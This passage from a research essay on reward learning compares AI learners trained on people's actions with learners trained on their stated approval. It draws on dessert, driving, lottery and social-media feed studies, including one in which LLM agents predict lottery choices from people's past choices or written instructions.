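Both signals should come from the same people, unlike at Meta, where the actions came from users and the judgments from annotators. Keane and Wasi (2013), in *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data*, also had to use two groups. They wanted two data sets with similar products, similarly complex choices and repeated choices by each person, but found that such pairs are rare, so they used supermarket purchases of frozen pizza and an Australian survey about pizza delivery. More people in the survey than in the purchase data chose almost entirely on one or two attributes, and more chose almost at random.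 Differences in overall noise did not explain this. But the shoppers and the survey respondents were different people choosing between different goods, so the contrast can't be attributed to the survey alone.

Both learners' data should also cover the same options, because some kinds of data contain more information than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the reward function more than demonstrations can. A demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two courses of action. An approval learner with such comparisons could choose differently from an action learner even if the person had no biases. Using the same options for both learners removes this advantage.

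The form of the answer also matters. *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses*, a Dutch study of yoghurt, found that preferences estimated from ratings differed significantly from those estimated from choices, although the two were strongly correlated. Both were stated preferences, so the difference did not come from acting versus approving. Participants in the dessert experiment therefore pick a dessert in both sessions, instead of picking one at dinner and scoring all the desserts the next day.

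Participants should also have the same information in both sessions, and the learner should have it too. *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) gives the example of a car's styling, which affects what people buy but is hard to record. If stylish cars also cost more, a model that includes price but not styling will underestimate how much buyers dislike paying. A survey that describes every car in full avoids this error, so purchase and survey data can give different results even when people's preferences are the same. In the dessert experiment, a cake that looks better on the plate than in its description would have a similar effect.

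### One model for both kinds of data

Martin suggested starting with CIRL for revealed preferences and RLHF for stated ones, but if the policies differed, the cause could be either the data or the algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists some ways interactive feedback differs from demonstrations. With feedback, the system can choose its questions to find out which aspects of behaviour matter, and the person doesn't have to perform the task well.

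Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, provide evidence that the algorithm alone can produce a large gap between the two learners. They trained several reward learners on a task in which a simulated agent steers around a wall to reach a goal. A program with access to the true reward function generated all the training data, so no human bias was involved. They then trained new agents on each learned reward function and scored them by the true one. The agent trained on the true reward scored −5.19, and the one trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.57. Agents trained on rewards from two versions of adversarial IRL, which learns from demonstrations, scored −27.3 and −30.7. Someone who saw only these scores and thought the data came from people might wrongly conclude that people's demonstrations don't match their preferences.

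Fitting the same kind of model to both data sets makes the comparison fairer. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this with six types of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. They used the same network design and reinforcement learning method throughout, and converted each demonstration into a comparison in which it was preferred to random behaviour. The type of feedback that worked best still varied from task to task, although all of it came from the same true rewards. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, fit a single reward function without converting one type of feedback into another. They give each type its own formula for how reward leads to a response. Dessert menus require neither conversion nor separate formulas, because the same noisy-choice formula applies to the dessert a person takes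 and the one they approve of.

A result could still depend on the particular algorithm. To check, the researcher can train a second algorithm on both data sets, which gives four learners in all:

| | Action data | Approval data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Learner A1 | Learner P1 |
| Algorithm 2 | Learner A2 | Learner P2 |

A1 and P1 differ only in their data, as do A2 and P2. If both pairs disagree on about a quarter of the test menus, the data are the likely cause. If only one pair does, the algorithm needs a closer look. Comparing A1 with P2, which is essentially what a test of CIRL against RLHF would do, mixes the effects of the data and the algorithm.

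### Ordinary behaviour instead of teaching

Action data should come from people who are choosing for themselves, because people who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much a person's behaviour should change in the paperclip example. Someone choosing only for themselves makes one paperclip and one staple only if they value the two exactly equally (θ = 0.5), while someone teaching the robot should do so whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

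In the paper's grid task, a simulated person acting for themselves went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A simulated person teaching the robot visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot made better decisions after the teaching demonstrations. The paper concludes that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate this way.

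Deliberate teaching by participants would spoil this experiment, although it is useful for training a robot. If Nora knew that her host would stock the kitchen according to what she ate, she might take the fruit to influence what the host bought. Her actions would then more closely match what she approves of, and the difference between the two learners would shrink for a reason unrelated to bias. Participants should therefore know that no machine will use their choices to serve them later. The researcher could tell a separate group that a machine is learning from them, and measure how much their choices change.

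Using ordinary behaviour also simplifies the action learner, because the experiment doesn't need a full CIRL game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if people act as though the robot weren't there, the robot can do no better than to run plain IRL and then follow the policy that is best under its average estimate of the reward.

### A noise parameter for each signal

Nora may grab a dessert while talking to a friend but answer the questionnaire carefully. Her choices would then be noisier than her judgements and have a lower λ. A learner that assumes the wrong λ still ranks the desserts correctly with unlimited data, but may not with little data.

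Suppose a learner thinks chips are equally likely to be worth 1 more to Nora than no chips or 3 less. It then sees her choose chips once. If it assumes a λ of 1, the probability that they are worth 1 more rises to 94 per cent. Their average value is then 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 3, or about 0.8, so the learner serves them. If it assumes a λ of 0.1, the probability rises only to 55 per cent, the average is about −0.8, and the learner doesn't serve them. The choice and the prior beliefs are the same in both cases, so the assumed noise alone changes the policy.

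*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether estimating λ separately for each type of feedback helps. Simulated people first gave five responses for each of four reward functions that the learner already knew. The learner chose the λ that made these responses most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses. When the responses were very noisy, using the estimated λ led to much lower regret than assuming a λ of 1, and did about as well as using the true λ.

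Overestimating λ did more damage than underestimating it. If someone always picks the best option, the true reward function is among those that best fit the data, whatever λ the learner assumes. But when someone makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises. A learner that assumes too high a λ can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake.

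Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting λ improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Using the same λ for both would have wrongly assumed that they were equally reliable.

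Applying this to desserts is harder because nobody knows the true reward function. The researcher can't separate λ from the size of the rewards using choices alone, since doubling one and halving the other gives the same probabilities. To estimate λ, participants could first play a game in which each dessert earns a known number of points, once choosing for themselves and once judging choices. But people may be more careful in a game than at dinner, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with a range of λ values and give more weight to the lower ones.

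Fitting λ can also partly compensate for a bias. In the simulations, it improved inference from short-sighted people, though not as much as correctly modeling their short-sightedness. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic. In the dessert experiment, a low λ for actions could therefore hide some of the effect of impatience.

Economists have long made a similar adjustment when they combine revealed and stated preferences. *Combining RP and SP data* (Hensher, Rose and Greene, 2007) describes adjusting for the difference in scale, which corresponds to λ, as popular practice. Researchers can then fit one model with shared preferences and another with separate preferences, and use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the model with separate preferences fits significantly better. Keane and Wasi report that many studies found no significant difference in average preferences once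 they allowed for scale. An apparent gap in Martin's proposal may likewise be mostly noise, though individuals can differ even when the averages agree.

In simulations, Helveston and colleagues found that the test can miss a problem when unrecorded attributes distort the purchase data and the survey distorts people's answers by the same amount in the same direction. It can also show a difference that doesn't exist when the purchases come from only a few sets of options, as often happens with cars. The dessert experiment should therefore use many menus.

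### Measures of how far apart the learners are

Policy disagreement is the most direct measure, because Martin asked whether the learners end up with different policies. But it depends on the menus, and it counts trivial and serious disagreements equally. It also ignores how the learners rank the options below their first choice. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner that ranks A first but C above B. The learner always picks A, so it looks perfect until A becomes unavailable and it picks C, the worst option.

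Regret measures how much a disagreement matters. The researcher calculates how much the approval learner's policy loses under the action learner's reward function, and vice versa. Using both reward functions avoids deciding in advance which signal is right, but it also means that regret can't show which one is. Since λ affects the size of the rewards, each loss should be divided by the difference between the best and worst outcomes under the same reward function.

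A third approach compares the reward functions themselves. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes differences that never affect which policy is best, such as paying a reward early and taking it back later. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen set of situations, and converts it into a distance:

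$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. Rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes. For a single choice of dessert, the distance depends only on the correlation between the two lists of values. The table gives all three measures for the menu of cake, fruit and salad, with the same values at each β as before.

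| β when acting and when judging | Desserts served | Regret by the action reward | Regret by the approval reward | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | Cake and cake | 0% | 0% | 0.12 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | Fruit and salad | 14% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | Cake and salad | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |

The distances in the first two rows are almost the same, but the learners serve different desserts only in the second row, so a small distance doesn't mean the policies agree. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret between the two best policies approaches zero as the distance does, provided the chosen situations cover the situations those policies reach.

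The distance between two reward functions can be misleading if the sampled situations poorly cover the places where they differ. One reward function was designed to show this. It matched the true one except near a distant point, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The distance was 0.017 when the situations came from an agent moving at random, which seldom got that far, and 0.397 when situations from an expert agent were added. An agent trained on this reward function scored −30.4, while one trained on the true reward function scored −5.19.

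Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC because its guarantee depends on the overall size of the rewards instead of the difference between the best and worst policies. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically. These distances also bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a large distance means that some change of policy would be an improvement under one reward function and a substantial loss under the other. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

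Computing a STARC distance requires knowing how actions change the environment, or at least having samples of those changes, and sampling adds error. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions whose true distance was zero. They could still rank several reward functions by similarity, but the number alone would have been badly misleading. Any distance between the action and approval learners should therefore be compared with the distance between two learners trained on the same signal, as with policy disagreement.

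Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results. In the grid experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, regret and two other measures of error were only loosely related (Cronbach's α, a measure of consistency, was 0.47), so a researcher who chose afterwards could often find one that showed a gap between the learners. Policy disagreement is the best main measure for Martin's question. Regret can show how much the disagreement matters, and a reward distance can indicate possible problems on menus outside the test.

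### A worked example

Suppose the researcher splits each participant's training data in half and trains a separate learner on each half, producing two action learners and two approval learners. On a test of 400 decisions, the two action learners disagree on 12 per cent and the two approval learners on 10 per cent. Each pair learned from the same people and the same signal, so these disagreements come from limited and noisy data. An action learner and an approval learner disagree on 25 per cent. The average within a signal is 11 per cent, which leaves about 14 percentage points to explain.

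All the learners should have the same amount of training data. If the action and approval learners in the main comparison used the full data sets, they would be less noisy than those in the baseline, and subtracting 11 points would remove too much.

With 400 independent decisions, the standard error of the 25 per cent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2 percentage points. But decisions by the same person are seldom independent. If 40 people make 10 decisions each, and disagreements within a person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and the standard error rises to 3.6 points. The excess of 14 points is slightly less certain still, since the baseline is also an estimate. The simplest way to calculate its error is to resample whole people, with all their decisions, and recompute the excess each time. Here it would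 be about 4 points, so the excess is unlikely to be chance.

Subtracting the baseline gives a low estimate of how often the two learners really disagree, because noise can also make them choose the same dessert when their data support different ones. If every menu has two desserts, and errors are independent and equally likely on all menus, the earlier correction for noise gives 18 per cent instead of 14.

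So far the example shows only that the signals lead to different policies. Suppose half of the test decisions concern tonight's dessert and half concern next week's. The learners disagree on 34 per cent of the first half and 16 per cent of the second, and the baseline is 11 per cent for both. Disagreement above the baseline then falls from 23 points for tonight's dessert to 5 for next week's, as we would expect from impatience. The remaining 5 points could be due to chance or something else.

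### Results for and against Martin's conjecture

Three results together would be strong evidence for the conjecture that differences in bias lead to different policies:

- The disagreement between signals clearly exceeds the disagreement within them, under both algorithms.
- The excess shrinks when the researcher weakens the suspected bias, and occurs mainly on menus where that bias would change the first choice.
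- A model with one set of preferences and two strengths of bias predicts new choices and judgements about as well as two unrelated reward functions do, and better than one reward function with two noise parameters.

Several results would count against it. If the excess were close to zero with a small standard error, the learners would have ended up with much the same policies, even if people often approved of something other than what they did. If the excess stayed the same when the bias weakened, or disappeared once people had the same information in both sessions, bias would be a poor explanation. If two unrelated reward functions predicted much better than any model with shared preferences, people's preferences might not have stayed the same, or the researcher might have modelled the wrong bias. A null result for desserts would be weak evidence about other decisions or other biases.

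A positive result can also arise from mistakes in the experiment:

| Failure | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning fails to find the best policy for one of the learned reward functions | Calculate the best option on each menu directly |
| The two signals have different noise, but the learners share one λ | Fit λ separately and repeat the analysis with other values |
| One signal provides more data or more informative data | Match the menus and the number of responses |
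| The desserts are nearly equal in value, so small errors change the first choice | Look at regret as well as disagreement |
| Participants notice something that the learner doesn't see | Use the same pictures and descriptions in both sessions, and record them |
| Participants are hungrier in one session | Hold both at the same time of day and record hunger |

The researcher can catch many of these before recruiting anyone by running the whole analysis on simulated people who have no biases but are as noisy as the real participants are likely to be. Any excess disagreement in that run must come from the method. A second run, with simulated people who are more impatient when they act than when they judge, would show whether the experiment can detect a difference of the size Martin had in mind.

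## Experiments with driving and with lotteries

Two experiments, one on driving and the other on gambling for small sums, have collected both action data and approval data from the same people. Each carries out part of Martin's test with real people, though neither meets all the conditions of the dessert experiment.

### Rating a copy of one's own driving

Engineers who want an automated car to suit its owner often train it on the owner's driving, which assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route that included tasks such as changing lanes around a slow car. On a later day, the students rode as passengers in simulated automated cars that repeated some of these tasks in four styles: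 the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students rated each car for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

The researchers did not tell the students that one of the cars was copying their driving. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks caused by the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. The researchers therefore adjusted the controls, changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out small sideways movements. Otherwise, people might have approved of a car because they knew it was driving like them.

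The team scored how defensive each driving style was, using measurements such as the gap to the car in front and the speed in a turn. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012), and 9 of the 15 preferred a style different from their own on at least one of the four test tasks.

Both results are weaker than they look. If people who prefer their own style picked another by accident on one task in five, about 59 per cent of them (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>), or 9 in 15, would do so at least once in four tasks. Accidents are a poorer explanation for the shift towards defensive driving, since there is no reason to expect them to favour one direction. But the test used to calculate the p-value treated about 60 results from 15 people as independent. If one person's results on different tasks had a correlation of 0.2, the t statistic would fall from 2.58 to about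 2.0, which is borderline significant.

The preference also depended on the task. It was significant when the car changed lanes with another car approaching fast and when it turned left at traffic lights. In a simpler lane change, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own, because several of them had left even larger gaps than the defensive car did. One student complained about the copy of their own driving: "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

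Many of the others were also wrong about how they drove. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent gave their highest rating to the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. But between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify their own style, and the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only .40.

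For Martin's argument, this means that a false belief may cause the divergence. A driver who wants to leave a gap of three seconds, and thinks they do, may leave two. Their preference is the same when they drive and when they rate, but they misjudge distances at the wheel. Students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so the correlation of .86 could also arise because those who liked a car assumed that it drove as they do.

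The experiment also falls well short of a full test. Basu and colleagues replayed a recording instead of training a learner, so the experiment can't show what a system trained on the same driving would do on a new road. The students could choose from only four styles, which may not have included the one they really wanted. Above all, the students acted only as drivers and judged only as passengers, so the change of role could explain the result without any bias. The researchers expected a difference for this reason, and they cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control.

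### Later studies of automated driving

In a later study, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let 14 people set the automated car's style themselves instead of choosing from a short list. The settings people chose often differed from how they had driven. The automated car went more slowly, accelerated more smoothly, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. The limited choice of styles therefore probably did not produce the earlier result, although these people were also passengers when they chose.

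Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, trained an action learner instead of replaying a recording. They trained a neural network on the driving of 30 people on a simulated highway, so that it learned how drivers differ in speed, following distance and lane changes. The network then imitated each of 24 new people from examples of their driving, matching their speed with 93.6 per cent accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81 per cent accuracy. These people also rode with a more cautious and a more aggressive version of their own style. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the imitation, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one.

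Some people wanted a more aggressive car, which a general wish for caution among passengers can't explain. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Schrum and colleagues found that more conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version and that self-described fast drivers tended to favour the aggressive one. Each person rode in each version only once, so some preferences in both directions may be noise.

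*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) is the closest replication of the original design. It used a simulator with a real car cabin on a moving platform. People steered along a winding country road while the system controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their steering. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 then rode with a replay of their own steering and with three automated styles based on earlier measurements of real drivers.

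| Style | Average comfort rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Passive, with gentle cornering and more room for oncoming lorries | 8.40 |
| Always in the middle of the lane | 7.92 |
| Replay of the person's own steering | 7.06 |
| Sporty, cutting corners | 5.80 |

Only 18 per cent clearly recognised their own replay, so few of the ratings could have come from people knowingly defending their own driving. But the replay was at a disadvantage because it reproduced every small steering error people made in an unfamiliar simulator. A learner that allowed for noise would average out many of these errors, so the difference between 8.40 and 7.06 probably exaggerates how far an action learner would fall short of what people approve of.

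In *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022) report that 24 people gave more positive feedback to a replay of their own drive than to three automated controllers, but the difference was statistically significant only for the fastest controller. Other studies found that people prefer a style different from their own. These findings could both hold if people mainly dislike fast or abrupt driving, and if how they rank their own driving depends on the alternatives. Haselberger and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether people prefer their own style as inconclusive.

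People may prefer cautious self-driving cars partly because they distrust the technology. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how a self-driving car should drive, and scored the answers from 0 for cautious to 1 for aggressive. The average was 0.48 for people's own driving and 0.38 for the car. Among those who said they at least somewhat trusted self-driving cars, the difference was not significant. Dandekar and colleagues similarly found that people prefer more cautious driving from a car they have seen crash, a preference that need not be a bias. But Craig and Nojoumian relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, and the correlation of .40 is good reason to doubt those descriptions.

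Chandrayee Basu, who led the original experiment, concluded that cars should learn from something other than demonstrations. For the dissertation *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu built approval learners that fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of drives. A single choice contains much less information than a recorded drive, so for some of the learners people also said why they preferred one drive. In simulations and user studies, adding these reasons captured people's preferences more accurately than using comparisons alone. Basu's approach replaces action data with approval data, whereas Martin would have kept both and used the differences between them.

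### Choices and instructions about lotteries

Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, economists at Monash University, did train a system on each signal. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, people first chose between two lotteries 13 times. With these choices still on the screen, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers paid each participant according to one lottery, drawn at random from the participant's new choices and the agent's, so participants had a reason to take both the instructions and the new choices seriously.

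For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's first 13 choices, and the other received the written instructions. The researchers then counted how many of the 13 new choices each agent predicted correctly. They didn't retrain the model, so both agents inferred preferences from the text they received.

Across 147 people, the agent given the choices predicted 75 per cent of the new choices, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71 per cent. Random guessing would get half right. Both agents did better on the easy questions, such as one where the first lottery was clearly worse than the second, so part of each score probably comes from choices that almost anyone would make.

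The two agents made different predictions in 25 per cent of cases. Each question had only two options, so exactly one agent was right in each of these cases. The agent with the choices led by 4 points, so it was right in 14 or 15 of every 25 disagreements, and the agent with the instructions in 10 or 11. Switching from instructions to choices would therefore change a quarter of the predictions but make them only slightly more accurate overall.

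The researchers repeated the analysis with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent given the choices still did better, but by a smaller margin. With the second model, the experiment has the four learners of the ideal design, which pairs each of two signals with each of two algorithms. Because the result held for both models, it is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one of them.

### Whether inconsistent choices explain the gap

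Six of the first 13 questions tested for patterns that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $3 to an 80 per cent chance of $4. If we divide both probabilities by four, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of $3 and a 20 per cent chance of $4. Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, implies that the person should still prefer the $3, but many people switch to the $4. A related test in the experiment removed the same chance of winning $3 from both lotteries. The researchers counted switches in either direction, so each person could make up to four.

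Twenty-four per cent of people made no switches, and for them the two agents did about equally well. Each additional switch was associated with a drop in accuracy of 2.2 percentage points for the agent given the choices and 4.4 points for the agent given the instructions. This looks like evidence for Martin's conjecture, since the gap between the signals grows with switching, which economists often regard as a bias.

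But random error would also produce these switches. Someone whose preferences follow the theory perfectly but who picks the wrong lottery one time in five will give three matching answers to a set of three related questions with probability 0.8<sup>3</sup> + 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.52. The experiment had two such sets, so they will avoid every switch with probability 0.52<sup>2</sup>, or 27 per cent, which is close to the 24 per cent who showed none. Some of the switching is probably a real Allais effect, because many earlier experiments have found one, but the count can't distinguish people with a strong bias from inattentive people. Inattentive people may also write worse instructions, which would widen the gap without any difference in bias.

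### Difficulty in writing instructions

To find out why the instructions did worse, the researchers had Claude write instructions too. Claude received each person's 13 choices and the same guidance the person had received, and wrote a description of that person's preferences. A new agent then used only this description. The table gives these results and those of a standard expected utility model that the researchers fitted to each person's choices.

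| Basis for the predictions | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 74% |
| The person's choices | 75% |
| Expected utility model fitted to the person's choices | 76% |

Claude's instructions did significantly better than people's own, and not significantly worse than the choices themselves. A written description can therefore contain nearly all the useful information in the choices, but people's descriptions usually didn't. Their instructions predicted only 69 per cent of the choices they were looking at as they wrote. Those that fitted these earlier choices better also predicted the new ones better.

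The AI-written instructions no longer beat people's own when GPT-5.4 wrote them, but the advantage returned when GPT-5.4 read Claude's instructions. So the weakness was in GPT-5.4's writing, and the result still supports the idea that description quality causes much of the gap.

Actions and instructions can also disagree because instructions are hard to write, which is a different cause from bias. A bias pulls a person's answers in a particular direction, while an incomplete instruction leaves the agent to guess what was left out. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. If the traveller's past bookings show that they regularly pay more to avoid long layovers, a dual-channel learner that followed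 Martin's argument literally would notice that the bookings and the instruction disagree, and might classify the dislike of layovers as a bias. But the traveller also disliked long layovers when giving the instruction, and mentioned only the price.

Simpler approval data would largely avoid this problem. The researchers could show people each pair of lotteries again and ask which one they would want themselves to choose, much as Benjamin and colleagues did with jobs and careers. If the answers matched people's choices, writing was the main difficulty. If they still differed, mainly where people had been drawn to a guaranteed prize, bias would be a better explanation.

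### Which agent people trusted

Participants also chose which of the two agents would act for them. Fifty-nine per cent chose the agent that had their past choices. Eighty-five per cent picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but 35 per cent ended up with the one that did worse.

Some of them were just unlucky, because conflicts arose on only about three of the 13 questions, and those questions determined which agent was better for any one person. But people's expectations were also wrong on average. Those who chose the agent with their instructions expected it to lead by 7.3 percentage points, but it trailed by 4.1. A designer therefore can't decide which signal to use by asking people which one represents them better.

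### How the standard of success favours one signal

Ellis and Huang scored both agents by how well they predicted later choices. This is a reasonable test of prediction, but it favours revealed preference because the later choices are also action data. Any bias in the first 13 choices is likely to affect the next 13 too, and an agent that copies the bias scores higher for it.

One of the later questions offered a 95 per cent chance of $1 or a 30 per cent chance of $5. Suppose someone tells the agent to take the lottery with the higher average payout, but chooses the likely $1 when answering this question themselves. An agent that follows the instruction picks the chance of $5, worth $1.50 on average compared with $0.95, and loses a point because its choice differs from the person's. It loses the point whether it made the choice the person really wanted, because their caution is a bias, or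 made a mistake, because the instruction was only an attempt to sound sensible.

The researchers knew that choices and preferences can differ. They didn't tell participants that the later choices would serve as the standard, since people might then have chosen to match their instructions or earlier choices instead of their true preferences. This makes the later choices more natural but doesn't remove any biases.

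The driving experiment has the opposite problem. Basu and colleagues judged every style by people's ratings, so a car that drove exactly as its owner did could win only if the owner also approved of it. Using a single standard in either experiment means choosing in advance which signal counts as correct. A fairer test would score each learner against both new choices and new judgements. If the agent that learned from choices won on the first and the agent that learned from instructions won on the second, each would just be better at predicting its own kind of data.

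### Martin's three questions in the two settings

The lottery experiment gives only an upper limit on how often people approve of something other than what they do. In 31 per cent of their first choices, people picked a different lottery from the one Claude took their instructions to recommend. That figure includes mismatches caused by vague instructions and careless choices as well as real disagreement. The driving studies measured approval more directly, but they measured people's approval of being driven, so they can't show how often drivers disapprove of their own driving.

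Neither setting provides good evidence that biases cause the differences, because no study strengthened or weakened a bias while keeping the rest of the situation the same. In the driving studies, the passenger's role, distrust of the car and mistaken beliefs about one's own driving could each produce the result. In the lottery study, the best-supported cause is difficulty in writing. Ellis and Huang also point out that choosing between lotteries leaves out two well-known reasons for stated and revealed preferences to differ: present bias and the wish to look good. Impatience was Martin's main example, so an experiment without it is also weak evidence against his conjecture.

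The lottery experiment is more informative about whether the learned policies differ, since the two agents used the same model and disagreed on a quarter of the decisions. But unlike the dessert experiment, it did not measure how often agents that learn from the same signal disagree, so nobody can tell how much of the 25 per cent is noise. Training one agent on each half of a person's choices would provide this baseline for choices. Instructions are harder to split, but people could write them twice on different days.

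## Feeds ranked by behaviour and by stated preference

Social media companies run action learners on a far larger scale than the lottery experiment, where agents learned from 13 choices or a short written description. A feed is a policy because its ranking algorithm picks which posts to show, and in what order, whenever someone opens the app. Companies typically train these algorithms on engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and the time people spend looking at a post. Engagement is action data, because people produce it while using the app for their own purposes.

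In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it, repost it or stay on it for at least two minutes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Inversion Problem* that such algorithms often predict behaviour, such as clicks, when their designers hope to learn what people prefer.

People's behaviour on a feed is harder to interpret than Nora's choice of dessert. Nora sees every dessert before she takes one, whereas people using a feed see only what the algorithm has picked, and mostly read from the top. The company also decides how much each kind of engagement counts, so the policy depends on these weights as well as on what users do.

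### Twitter's feed and what its users wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's feed with its users' stated preferences in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, a feed that requires no learning. Each person then saw these roughly twenty tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

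The chronological feed separates the algorithm's effect from people's own decisions about whom to follow, since someone's feed may be angry because they followed angry people. They may also prefer the angriest tweets from those people and have no way to ask for them, so the researchers needed a judgement of each tweet. If engagement were a good guide to what people say they want, their judgements should clearly have favoured the algorithm's tweets over the most recent ones.

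On average, people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological tweet about 52 per cent of the time, and a political one about 45 per cent of the time. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Random error in people's answers is a poor explanation for the political result, because it should affect both sets of tweets equally.

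The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Readers judged their authors to be angrier by 0.75 standard deviations, and felt angrier themselves by 0.37. Across the whole feed, the algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the author's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made people feel worse about their own political opponents.

Milli and colleagues also built a third, exploratory feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer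 attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

It is hard to say whether this feed is less biased than the original. People who don't want to see their opponents' tweets may be avoiding abuse, or they may be avoiding arguments that could change their minds. The second motive would bias their judgements, and using those judgements to correct the algorithm would replace one bias with another.

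The researchers sorted tweets for the third feed using people's answers about those same tweets. A trained approval learner would have to predict people's answers about tweets they had never judged. The third feed therefore had no prediction errors, though an accidental yes could help a tweet into it. With only three possible answers, many tweets also tied. If someone said yes to 14 tweets, their feed contained a random ten of them. When the researchers instead broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile to political opponents, the feed became much less hostile and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side, so its political make-up depended partly on how ties were broken.

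The small pool of tweets could also have affected the result. The algorithm had selected about half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been rare. An approval learner choosing from millions of tweets might have found some from opponents that people wanted to see.

### Two selves in front of one feed

The model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan offers one explanation for a feed that keeps people longer without pleasing them more. In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. If a post tempts the impulsive self, the user stays; otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay.

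A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what happens when engagement rises. Suppose Nora opens a feed to catch up with her friends, who have written ten new posts. Her forward-looking self values each of these posts at 2 and anything after them at 0. Looking at any post takes time worth 1 to her. If nothing tempts her, she leaves after ten posts with a net value of 20 − 10 = 10.

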